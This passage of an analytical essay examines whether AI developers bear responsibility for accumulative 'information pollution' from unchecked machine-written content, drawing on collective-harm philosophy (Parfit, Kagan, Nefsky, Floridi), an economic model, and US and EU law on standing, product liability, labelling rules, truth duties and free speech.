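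A few institutions have begun to allot shares of this kind. arXiv, for example, limits how often researchers can submit papers. But nobody has set such limits for the whole web, and it would be hard to do. A litre of exhaust does much the same damage whoever emits it, but web pages of the same length may waste readers' time or save a life. Governments that set limits would also be rationing speech. Yet if an act could be wrong only where shares had been allotted, nobody could do wrong by adding to the pollution of the open web, which seems too lenient. Even before there were clean-air laws, a factory owner who could have stopped most of the smoke by closing a flap but didn't was behaving badly.

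Kernohan argues that appeals to victims' rights don't work well for accumulative harms either. If one factory poisons a stream, the people downstream can say it violated their rights, but it is hard to name the driver who violated the rights of a child with asthma. Kernohan concludes that regulators should aim to prevent harm to people's interests.

### Seventeen minutes a month

Suppose ten million people each use an AI system to publish ten unchecked pages a month, and each page takes an average of a hundred-thousandth of a second from each of 100 million readers. That would be the average if one reader in 100,000 spent a second on the page before moving on. The lost time counts as a harm for the same reason as the rest of the verification burden.

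| Source of the cost | Cost to each reader | Cost to all readers together |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 0.00001 seconds | 17 minutes |
| One user's ten pages | 0.0001 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| All users' pages | 17 minutes | 28 million hours |

Together, the users take more than three hours a year from every reader. Yet each user can argue that their own share is trivial, because no reader would notice if that one user stopped, and a reader who complained about losing a ten-thousandth of a second would sound ridiculous.

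The right-hand column makes the plea harder to accept. If the user saved half an hour by not checking the pages, other people lost nearly three hours in total as a result, though no individual lost that much. If this were the only user, it would be odd to say that the pages harmed anyone. The plea therefore depends on whether we may judge one user's pages without considering other users' pages.

### A thousand torturers

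Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the best-known argument that we may not ignore the effects of our acts just because they are imperceptible. In his example, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a dial up by a thousand steps, until the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns up the dials of all thousand victims by a single step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. David Edmonds compares this to walking across a lawn at night, when one more walker makes no visible difference.

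The torturers surely still act wrongly, and Parfit gave two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. In a later talk, Parfit imagined volunteers in an experiment who say every five seconds whether their pain has just increased. They might answer no every time and yet be in much more pain after a few minutes. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

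Parfit also argued in the talk against ignoring trivial effects. Suppose a million people can each choose between giving one person an extra year of life and giving each of a million people an extra minute. If they all choose the minute, each recipient gets a million minutes, or nearly two years, even though the year seems the better choice. Small burdens add up in the same way when ten million users impose them on the same readers.

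Users have excuses that the torturers lack. Their pages may be useful to somebody, and they may not know how many other people are publishing unchecked pages. In a principle about groups who could help others, Parfit says that each member ought to act if they know the relevant facts and believe that enough others will act too. A user who reasonably doesn't know how many unchecked pages are being published is less open to criticism for adding more.

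### Whether some act must make a difference

The users' acts may make more difference than they seem to. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sold. Most purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know how many chickens others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is the suffering of one chicken.

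The same reasoning applies to lost time. Suppose every reader has a bus to catch that month after they finish reading, and they reach the stop at times spread evenly over an hour around its departure. The delay from one user's pages has about a 1 in 36 million chance of making a given reader miss the bus. Among 100 million readers, that is about three missed buses a month, though the user will never find out which readers missed them.

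Kagan accepts that the argument fails for someone who knows enough. A customer who is certain that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day can buy the 67th without affecting the butcher's order. The town with 90 fake danger reports is similar, since six would have been enough to make the residents ignore them all. If 90 different people had posted one fake each, no single post would have made a difference. But those who didn't know how many other fakes there would be would still have risked their neighbours' safety.

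Some harms don't seem to have a trigger like the butcher's order. Kagan adapts the torture case so that one victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches. The victim reports no pain with every switch off and agony with every switch on. If no single switch changed how the victim felt, the victim's report would stay the same after each one, and would still be "no pain" with all thousand on. So at least one switch must make a felt difference, though it might be very small, such as the victim reporting mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

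The philosopher Julia Nefsky isn't persuaded by the appeal to expected value. She thinks that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that for others the chance is so small that we can ignore it for practical purposes. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* describes harms with no sharp cutoff, where there may be no fact about whether a given total is harmful. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) defends the appeal to expected value, and Parfit's example of a nuclear engineer supports that defence. The engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, because the number of people roughly makes up for the small chance. Likewise, with 100 million readers, it is hard to dismiss a user's effects just because each is unlikely.

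### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky holds that an act can help bring something about without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, points out that people often think their vote helps their candidate, even though they don't expect it to decide the election.

According to *The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023), an act can help bring about an outcome only if, at the time of acting, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way, and might still happen partly because enough of them do. Suppose the passengers on a leaking ship bail out water with buckets when infallible pumps are about to start. Their bailing may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it doesn't help, because the ship was never going to sink.

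On this view, users who check their pages help limit what readers lose, as long as the size of the loss isn't already settled. By the same reasoning, users who publish unchecked pages help cause it. Nefsky thinks the resulting duty is what Kant called imperfect, which leaves people some choice about when to fulfil it. Users wouldn't have to check every page, but would have to check enough of them over time.

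Asker objects that the account fails by Nefsky's own standards, because helping doesn't provide a reason that applies across the whole range of cases and outweighs minor conveniences. There is also the question in another paper's title, *What Is the Point of Helping?* If readers would be no better off without one user's pages, it isn't obvious why the user should spend half an hour checking them. The user's excuse that their contribution is trivial is weaker than it first appears, but philosophers haven't agreed on what is wrong with it.

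### One decision about every page

The developer of the AI system is in a different position. Suppose the developer could add a step in which the system compares a draft with its sources and asks the user to confirm anything doubtful, and that this would halve the time readers lose on each page. Leaving out the step would then take more than eight extra minutes a month from every reader. This decision has a large effect whether or not there are unnoticeable harms, and whether or not an act can help without making a difference.

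The developer could still argue that the step isn't worth the time it takes users. Kagan notes that when we condemn a factory owner for polluting, we assume that there was a safer alternative. If the extra step took users two minutes a page, they would spend about 200 million minutes a month on it and readers would save more than 800 million, so it would clearly be worthwhile. If it took users ten minutes a page, it would take more time than it saved. The developer would then have a good reason to leave it out, but the reason wouldn't be that the effect was trivial.

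A developer's responsibility also depends on its scale. If a hundred developers each supplied a hundredth of the pages, each developer's decision to leave out the step would take up about five seconds of each reader's time a month. A hobbyist whose program has 50 users can claim that their effect is trivial almost as easily as the users can, but large developers can't, because their products are so widely used that each design decision matters.

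### Users, platforms and rival models

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count the erosion of shared knowledge among the risks that can build up without any single AI system behaving badly. They say that responsibility for such risks becomes diffuse, and a developer may try to pass it on.

A developer may still be responsible when users choose to publish its system's drafts unchecked. The users' responsibility for that choice is the developer's most obvious defence, but it needn't reduce the developer's own. If a hotel leaves its room keys on the front desk and a thief takes one, the thief is to blame, but the guests can still complain to the hotel. A developer may also know more than any user, because each user sees only their own ten pages, while the developer can often tell how people in general use the system. The defence is very weak if the developer advertised the system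 as a way to publish a hundred articles a day, and stronger if users get round a safeguard or find a use nobody could have foreseen.

Developers can also point out that platforms chose to distribute the pages. Readers lose nothing to a page that no platform or search engine shows them. If platforms showed half as many of these pages, the loss would fall from 17 minutes to about eight. If the developer also halved the time lost to each page, it would fall to about four. Because the total loss is the number of pages shown multiplied by the time lost to each, we can't divide the 17 minutes into the platforms' part and the developer's part. Each could have prevented half of the loss alone. Platforms also have to spend money on filtering, and material that is never distributed still burdens some people who receive it, such as the editor of *Clarkesworld*.

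The hardest defence to answer is that another model would have supplied the same content. This defence doesn't depend on the developer's effect being small. According to LSE's *New paper by Nikhil Venkatesh on structural injustice* (2023), much recent work is about whether an act can be too tiny to make any expected difference. Venkatesh's paper also covers pre-emption, where an act makes no difference because something else would have caused the same result. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, similarly ask whether it is wrong to add to a harm that would happen anyway.

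Parfit has a good reply. Suppose X tricks someone into drinking a deadly poison, but Y kills the victim in another way before it takes effect. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit holds that both act wrongly because together they harm the victim, who would have lived if both had acted differently. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and an uninvolved person had all acted differently, so Parfit attributes the harm only to the smallest group of whom this is true. Two developers are like X and Y if either of them alone would have flooded the web. Neither makes a difference given what the other does, but together they make every reader lose 17 minutes a month.

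The defence is often factually wrong as well. Suppose the developer adds the extra step and half of its users leave for a rival without it. The loss falls from 17 minutes to about 12.5, so each reader still saves about four minutes. The step would achieve nothing only if every user left. Even on Nefsky's account, a rival's plans make the developer's restraint superfluous only if they guarantee the outcome, as the infallible pumps did, and business plans rarely do.

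Competition limits what one developer can achieve alone. But Parfit says that people who could persuade their group to do something better ought to do so. A developer that would lose its users by acting first therefore has a reason to seek a common standard with its rivals.

### Holding people responsible without finding fault

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) proposes a way to assign responsibility for harms that arise from many acts, none wrong in itself. We identify the harm, find everyone who helped to cause it, and by default hold each fully responsible, whatever they intended. People can escape responsibility by showing that they weren't involved. The rest then have a reason to change what they do, and we repeat the process until the result is acceptable.

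The proposal draws on how artificial neural networks learn, which involves passing an error back through the connections that produced it. It also resembles strict liability, under which the operator of a nuclear plant may be liable for an accident even if nobody proves carelessness.

Floridi illustrates this with two Dutch cases. Traffic rules allowed at most two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined two others, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were responsible, because any of them could easily have put things right. On one river, at most three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because moving would have been much harder for the others.

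Floridi assigns responsibility in order to prevent harm. It would be absurd to blame every user fully for 28 million lost hours, but he allows us to adjust people's shares according to how well they could have avoided the outcome, and by that standard the developer's share is far larger than any user's. A user who stops publishing saves each reader a ten-thousandth of a second, while the developer can save each reader minutes. Platforms that can show people fewer of the pages would also have a large share.

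Floridi admits that the method can be unfair to people who couldn't have prevented a harm, though he thinks it helps if everyone knows the rule in advance. He also worries that the method could make people too cautious and discourage innovation. The political theorist Robert Jubb doubts that contributing to a collective harm always makes people liable for its costs. He suggests that people should have as much control over their liabilities as is compatible with others having similar control. Users would have very little control if what they owed depended on what ten million strangers did. A developer has more control, since it can test a system before release and change it afterwards.

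Floridi describes the method as a way of caring for the system that people's actions affect, which fits his view that things other than people can be wronged. But he also says it works with any account of which outcomes are good. Someone who cares only about readers' lost time could use it unchanged.

### Why cheaper AI could mean more pollution

Economists can also explain pollution without blaming anyone. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models a market with one platform, many content producers, and consumers who differ in how easily they can check content. All of them act in their own interest. The platform decides how much to moderate and what to promote. Producers then decide how much high-quality and low-quality content to make, and consumers decide whether to check what they see.

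The trouble comes from externalities, which are costs or benefits to people other than the one making the decision. Producers of low-quality content pay to make it but don't pay for the damage it does. In words, the model's formula is:

cost to society of one more item = producer's cost + direct harm to consumers + value of the trust lost

In this model, trust is a stock that declines unless it is replenished. Low-quality content speeds the decline, so one year's pollution can still do damage the next. Checking, by contrast, has a positive externality because it makes quality easier for everyone to judge, but consumers count only their own benefit and so check too little. The platform may make things worse by promoting low-quality content that holds people's attention.

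In Zhang and Zhang's model, cheaper AI increases pollution because they assume that AI can replace human labour in low-quality work but mainly assists it in high-quality work. Under their main simulation's settings, their cost formula implies that AI makes up about 88% of the cost of low-quality content and 27% of the cost of high-quality content. A 10% fall in the price of AI therefore makes low-quality content nearly 9% cheaper and high-quality content only about 3% cheaper, so producers shift towards low quality. In one comparison, low-quality content made up 57% of what consumers saw when AI cost 1.4 units and 95% when it cost 0.6.

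These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The difference in how AI and labour combine guarantees larger savings on low-quality content only if AI is cheap enough relative to labour. The assumption about high-quality work already looks doubtful in mathematics, where AI systems find new results themselves. If AI can replace skilled labour too, cheaper AI might reduce the cost of good content just as quickly. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that their model is simplified and that they didn't estimate its parameters from real data. They call the polluted outcome unique, but their theorem shows only that at least one such outcome exists.

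The model also can't show that slop is harmful, because it defines low-quality content partly by the harm it does to consumers and to trust. It shows how that harm could grow if it exists. Even with that assumption, cheaper AI had a much clearer effect on pollution than on welfare in the simulations, where the price of AI had a correlation of −0.77 with pollution and only 0.17 with welfare.

The model includes a price for AI, and producers use more AI when that price falls, but it doesn't include AI developers. It therefore can't be used to determine how much responsibility developers bear, though it suggests that a price cut could increase pollution even if nobody used the system in a new way.

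The model also doesn't require any victim other than people. Its pollution index weights each kind of damage according to how much it reduces social welfare. When Zhang and Zhang made checking easier in a simulation, trust fell from 0.312 to 0.236 but welfare rose by 1.6%, an improvement by the model's own measure.

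## What AI developers can be held to account for

A developer may act wrongly by leaving out a safeguard that would have saved every reader eight minutes a month, but a reader is unlikely to win a lawsuit over so small a loss. Courts mostly deal with specific injuries to individuals. Regulators can act without an injured person, but lawmakers have so far given them rules mainly about marking and labelling.

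### A letter in a desk drawer

American federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have "standing", a personal stake in the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) shows what this requires when the complaint is about false information. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, checked people's names against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. When one of them, Sergio Ramirez, tried to buy a car, the salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list".

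Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in question, while the alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in its own files. The Court decided, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could seek damages for the company's careless procedures.

The salesman was misled, and Ramirez suffered for it without being misled himself. Courts have long let people sue for defamation over losses of this kind, so lawyers are used to weakly distinct harms, at least when the false statement is about the person who suffers.

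The alerts on the other 6,332 people were much like the unread pages in case A. The Court compared their files to an insulting letter kept in its writer's desk drawer, and said such a letter harms nobody.

A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that a court could remedy. Physical and financial injuries always count as concrete. Less tangible ones count if they closely resemble injuries that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to a reputation. Congress can't make an injury concrete just by passing a law. In the Court's example of a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbour's land, the neighbour can sue but someone in Hawaii can't, even under a statute that gives everyone the right to. The Court also considered a law that would give every American a right to clean air and $100 from any business that broke a pollution law. Unharmed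 people couldn't sue under it in federal court. A right to a clean information environment would presumably meet the same objection.

Many people harmed by synthetic content are more like the neighbour in Maine. If the reader in case C is hurt in the flood, the injury is physical. A magazine that pays people to read machine-written submissions has lost money. Even a small annoyance may count as a concrete injury. In *Drazen v. Pinto* (2023), a federal appeals court in Atlanta decided that a single unwanted text message did, because it resembled the invasions of privacy that courts already recognised, although it was much less serious. An unwanted machine-written email is similar, but a web page is less so, because the reader found it while looking for something.

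Causation is a bigger obstacle. A reader who loses 17 minutes a month to pages from ten million users can't say how much of that loss each developer's system caused, or what an order against one developer would change.

Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, criticise the decision for greatly weakening privacy laws that rely on private lawsuits. They note that state courts don't have the same limits on standing. But even a plaintiff with standing can win only if the defendant broke a law.

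### What Europe will compensate

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on defective products and makes clear that software is a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December.

An injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But only human beings can claim, and only for damage on a closed list:

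- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except for the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, pre-publication text) says that a purely economic loss isn't enough by itself to create liability. It also treats AI providers as manufacturers but doesn't count information as a product, so the rules don't cover the content of e-books or media files.

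The EU's Court of Justice had already made a similar distinction in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader kept it on for about three hours and had a toxic reaction. The Court decided that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

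A patient who takes the wrong dose of a medicine because of a chatbot could therefore face a difficult argument. The patient would say the software malfunctioned, and the developer would say the complaint is about information. The developer's position is stronger in case B, where the patient reads the chatbot's answer on a web page that someone else published.

In case C, the reader's injury is on the list. Some of the directive's rules would also help the reader. A developer's liability isn't reduced because a third party, such as the user who posted a fake, contributed to the damage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely. But the reader still has to identify a defective product, and a system that makes realistic videos on request is doing what people bought it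 to do. A lawyer might argue that a system is defective if it doesn't mark its videos as the law requires. A court must presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, but only if the rule is meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Lawmakers probably didn't require the marks to protect people from floods.

Case D involves no damage on the list, since the searchers lose time and the writers lose income. *Clarkesworld* also couldn't claim, because it is a business and its loss was economic. The directive still allows compensation for such losses under national law on other grounds.

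### Claims by people who were not deceived

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the right to use a road. A state or city can usually sue over one, and a court can order the defendant to stop or to pay for the cleanup. In 2017, for example, a California appeals court required three companies to pay into a fund to make old houses safe from lead paint. Private individuals can sue only if their loss differs in kind from everyone else's.

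Public nuisance is the legal doctrine closest to the idea of polluting a shared environment, and it doesn't require anyone to have been deceived. American school districts have used it to sue the companies behind Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, arguing that the platforms' designs harmed pupils' mental health and left schools to deal with the results. In 2024 a state judge in Los Angeles dismissed school districts' suits, but a few months later a federal judge in Oakland let most of the nuisance claims go ahead. Other courts have been wary of extending the doctrine to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law doesn't cover making and selling a lawful product.

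To use the doctrine against an AI developer, a state would first need a court to recognise a public right to an information environment in which people can reasonably believe one another. Courts have recognised public rights to roads and clean water, but this right would go considerably further. The state would then have to show that the developer's system had damaged that environment, but the experiments on trust have found mostly small effects. It would also have to explain what cleaning up would involve. A fund for editors, archives and local reporters seems more practical than having a court decide which pages to remove.

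Investors can already recover losses caused by lies they never heard. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company had falsely denied that it was discussing a merger, and shareholders sold their shares too cheaply before the merger became public. Under a theory called fraud on the market, the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that the shareholders had relied on the denial, because they had relied on the market price and that price reflected the denial. If a false report lowers a share's price from $20 to $18, someone who sells 100 shares without having seen the report loses $200 because other people believed it.

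The theory works because a share has a price, which passes on the effect of a false statement and shows its size. General trust has no price, so nobody can look up how far it has fallen. Even when synthetic reports move a share price, the developer is usually the wrong defendant. Later Supreme Court decisions allow private investors to sue only whoever had ultimate authority over a false statement, not those who merely helped. The person with that authority would normally be whoever published the report.

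American false advertising law goes further in one respect, because it protects someone other than the person deceived. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that a customer tricked into buying a disappointing product can't sue under the federal Lanham Act, but a business that loses sales or reputation because of the trick can. A novelist might therefore have a claim against a publisher who advertises machine-written novels as written by people, if the novelist can show that the advertising was false or misleading and reduced their sales. No such claim exists in case D, where every page is accurate and honestly labelled. A developer also has a good defence unless its own advertising was misleading.

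Market-share liability applies when an injured person can't tell whose product caused the injury. Many pregnant women took the drug DES, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and the daughters often couldn't find out which one had supplied their mothers. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company had to pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills the mother took. Under the same rule, if a magazine spent an extra $10,000 on reading machine-written submissions, a developer with 30% of the market would owe it $3,000. The developer couldn't avoid paying by arguing that another model would have supplied the same stories.

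But many American courts have refused to adopt this rule, and the ones that adopted it were dealing with practically identical products. Chatbots differ in how often they invent facts, how easily they let users produce text in bulk, and whether they prompt anyone to check it. A developer with good safeguards could fairly object to paying the same rate as one without any. The magazine would also need a law that makes developers liable for the cost of reading stories that other people chose to submit.

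People who have to check AI output have had more success against those who send it to them. HaystackID reports that a database of court decisions about material invented by AI, mostly false citations, had 2,022 entries in September 2026, of which 1,379 were American. A judge or an opposing lawyer often discovers the invention before it misleads anybody, but only after spending time looking for a case that doesn't exist. American federal judges can penalise the lawyer who filed it and make that lawyer pay the other side's costs. This remedy works because every court filing, unlike an anonymous web page, is signed and goes before a judge who can impose the penalty.

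Volunteers often have no remedy except to stop accepting material. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. According to HaystackID, the share of reports that proved to be real fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025, which the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, attributed to AI. The maintainers went from reading an average of fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20. They stopped paying for reports in January 2026, including those from honest researchers.

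### Marks, labels and fines

If the law imposes a duty on everyone and a public authority enforces it, nobody has to find an injured person. The main example is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers, who include most developers, must make their systems mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. They must also make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious.

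Deployers must add visible or audible labels to deepfakes and to AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They needn't label text that a person has properly reviewed, or that is under editorial control, if someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Correcting the spelling doesn't count as review. This exemption roughly follows Willison's idea that the fault in slop is publishing what nobody has checked. But the duty to label text covers only matters of public interest, so a thousand unreviewed recipes need no visible label. Neither duty applies to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, even if they post a deepfake on social media.

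The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave developers of systems already on the market before 2 August extra time, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply.

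Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company, or group of companies, provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Office can also impose daily penalties to make such a company obey an order.

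The AI Act comes close to naming the information environment as something worth protecting. The part of its preamble that explains the marking rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 133*, refers to the effect of synthetic content on "the integrity and trust in the information ecosystem". It then lists new risks of misinformation, manipulation, fraud, impersonation and deception of consumers, all of which are harms to people. The passage gives a reason for the rule without creating a duty to the ecosystem, so it is at most weak evidence that lawmakers regard pollution as a strongly distinct harm.

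*Transparency as Architecture* (2026) describes the purpose of the marking rule as restoring "epistemic trust in digital content". Marks can do only part of this, since they show where something came from and not whether it is true. People may believe an unmarked lie that someone typed by hand more readily than a careful machine-written summary that carries a mark, since AI labels can make even true statements less credible. Marks could be more useful to developers, who could use them to keep machine-written text out of their training data.

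California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. According to HaystackID, it covers publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must offer a free tool that detects content made by their systems and embed a hidden disclosure containing the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The Act covers images, audio and video but not text, so it would not have helped *Clarkesworld*. Only public lawyers, such as the attorney general, can enforce it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million.

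Hidden disclosures could also help private plaintiffs. The daughters in the DES case had to rely on market shares because no record connected the pills to their makers. If a fake video contains the name of the system that made it, the victim at least knows which developer to investigate. But the disclosure doesn't have to name the user who requested the video, and it only helps if nobody has removed it.

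### Harm to society

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argued in 2021 that European AI policy paid too little attention to people other than the direct victims. Smuha distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm sets back one person's interests, and collective harm sets back those of a group of people in a similar position. Societal harm sets back an interest of society as a whole, such as equality, democracy or the rule of law. Suppose a facial recognition system wrongly identifies Black people as suspects. Someone arrested by mistake suffers individual harm, the people the system treats unfairly suffer collective harm, and there is societal harm if the law no longer treats people equally.

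When a fake video misleads a resident of the town about the dam vote, that resident suffers individual harm. All the misled residents together suffer collective harm. The town suffers societal harm when it can no longer settle the question. Smuha argues that societal harm doesn't reduce to the other two. As with the loss of shared trust, this needn't make societal harm strongly distinct, because it still falls on people.

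Smuha's main point is that if the law relies on injured people to complain, it will deal badly with harms that nobody feels much individually. Smuha borrows remedies from environmental law, where governments faced the same problem with smoke and dirty water. Developers could be required to assess their effects on society and let the public comment, and independent bodies could monitor those effects. Citizens could have rights to information and to go to court without showing that they were personally harmed.

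European law allows action against AI companies in some cases without proof of individual loss. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the national authority, whether or not they have lost anything. Since 27 July 2026, approved consumer organisations have also been able to bring cases over breaches of the Act that harm consumers collectively. They can obtain an order to stop a breach without proving that any individual consumer suffered a loss. These organisations resemble the guardians that New Zealand appointed to act for a river, except that they act for people.

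But regulators can only enforce existing duties, and those that address societal harm directly are vague about pollution. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which it defines as including foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole. The voluntary code that explains these duties concentrates on four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A campaign that used a model to mislead voters could be harmful manipulation, but ten million people publishing unchecked pages would be hard to describe that way, because they aren't trying to manipulate anybody.

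The very largest platforms and search engines have a more relevant duty. Under *Recital 136* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they are supposed to use the new marks to help find and reduce systemic risks from the spread of synthetic content, including risks to elections and "civic discourse". This duty comes from a separate law, the Digital Services Act, and applies to companies that distribute content, not to developers as such. A company that does both may have the duty for its distribution business.

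### A duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a more direct duty in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They are concerned with careless speech, their term for answers that sound helpful and confident but contain mistakes, misleading references or one-sided information. Each mistake may be too small for anyone to notice, but Wachter and colleagues fear that together the mistakes will gradually degrade what people know and make it more uniform.

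"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds that European law contains only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly for particular sectors, and that none clearly covers careless speech by a general-purpose chatbot. It therefore proposes a legal duty for developers to reduce careless speech, and open, democratic procedures for deciding how to bring models closer to the truth.

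The proposal deals well with accumulative harm because it applies to the developer's single decision about how carefully the system should treat facts, so nobody has to trace an injury to a particular answer. Like the duty of care that Shiffrin mentions, it doesn't depend on whether anyone meant to deceive.

A duty to be truthful is much less useful when the content is accurate. A developer could comply perfectly and still supply all the pages in case D. The duty also wouldn't help much with case C, since people who want a fake video of a flood aren't asking the system for the truth. A system that refused to write anything false couldn't write novels, so the duty has to apply only when the system presents something as fact. When experts disagree, the developer needs a way to express the disagreement without treating every fringe opinion as a serious possibility. A duty to take reasonable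 steps, such as checking sources and admitting uncertainty, is easier to defend than a duty to be right.

### What developers have promised

Some developers already say they aim at something similar. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them to be honest, partly because a healthy information environment will depend more on AI systems as these become more influential. It notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best way to respond to all of them. This is close to the idea that a developer makes a single decision that covers every page.

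Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should not lie, and they should help users reason without steering them towards an agenda. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also promised not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

Both documents mainly cover how a model should treat the person it is talking to and what it should refuse to do. They contain much less guidance on a user who asks for a thousand harmless but useless articles. Claude's honesty rules apply only to what it sincerely asserts, so they don't prevent it from writing a one-sided essay when a user asks for one. This is reasonable because students and lawyers need such essays, but it leaves the user to decide where the essay goes.

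Probably no one outside the companies can enforce these promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads its customers, and it has done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. It would have to show that the company made a specific, false claim that mattered to customers. "We never sell your data" is specific enough, but a hope that a model will be good for public discussion probably isn't. Customers who lost money because of a false promise may also be able to sue under state law, but the companies promised nothing to people who only read what customers publish. The companies can also rewrite the documents whenever they like.

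Politicians' promises have the same weakness. Weedon and colleagues describe a code of conduct on AI for political parties in Quebec. The province's legislature unanimously urged parties to follow it in March 2026, but a party that breaks it risks only public criticism. That risk may be enough to influence a party shortly before an election, or a developer whose customers care about its reputation.

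### Free speech

A law against polluting the information environment would restrict what people may say, so in the United States it would face First Amendment scrutiny. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal. The government argued that such lies harmed something shared by making real medals less meaningful. A plurality of the justices replied that the government had no evidence that the lies had lowered the public's opinion of medals, and that other people could expose the liars. They also rejected the idea that false statements in general lack constitutional protection.

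The case leaves room for some duties of care for developers, since fraud and defamation are still illegal. But to punish false synthetic content for eroding trust, a state would need much better evidence than the government had about medals. Narrower rules have failed too. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice challenged it.

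A judge can apply a rule about quantity without deciding what is true, but such a rule raises a different First Amendment problem. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court let New York control how loud concerts in Central Park could be. But in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it rejected limits on campaign spending because they reduced how much people could say. A limit on how many pages someone may publish looks more like a limit on spending than a limit on noise. A company can set such a limit for its own users without raising a First Amendment problem, because the amendment restrains governments, not companies.

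European lawmakers have more freedom, but they too have to justify restrictions. Regulation 2026/1744 bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems not meant for this purpose if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with them and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. So European law can hold a developer responsible for what its users choose to make. In the preamble, lawmakers defend the ban as closely tailored because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people. An equally narrow ban on slop would be hard to write because slop has no identifiable victim and some people enjoy it.

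### Volume and false accusations

Silbey and Hartzog object that rules based on disclosure don't adequately account for how much sheer volume affects what readers can find. Case D supports their objection, since the labels there don't make the better pages easier to find.

Marks that software can read may still help by making filtering easier. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 stories, half of them machine-written, and 400 of those 500 still carry a mark. A filter can set the 400 aside, leaving 600 stories to read, of which 100 are machine-written. Search engines could also use marks to let people choose what they see. But Weedon and colleagues warn that people can remove or fake such marks, and those who most want to avoid a filter have the most reason to try. They also report research in which AI labels changed who people thought had made something but not how persuasive they found it.

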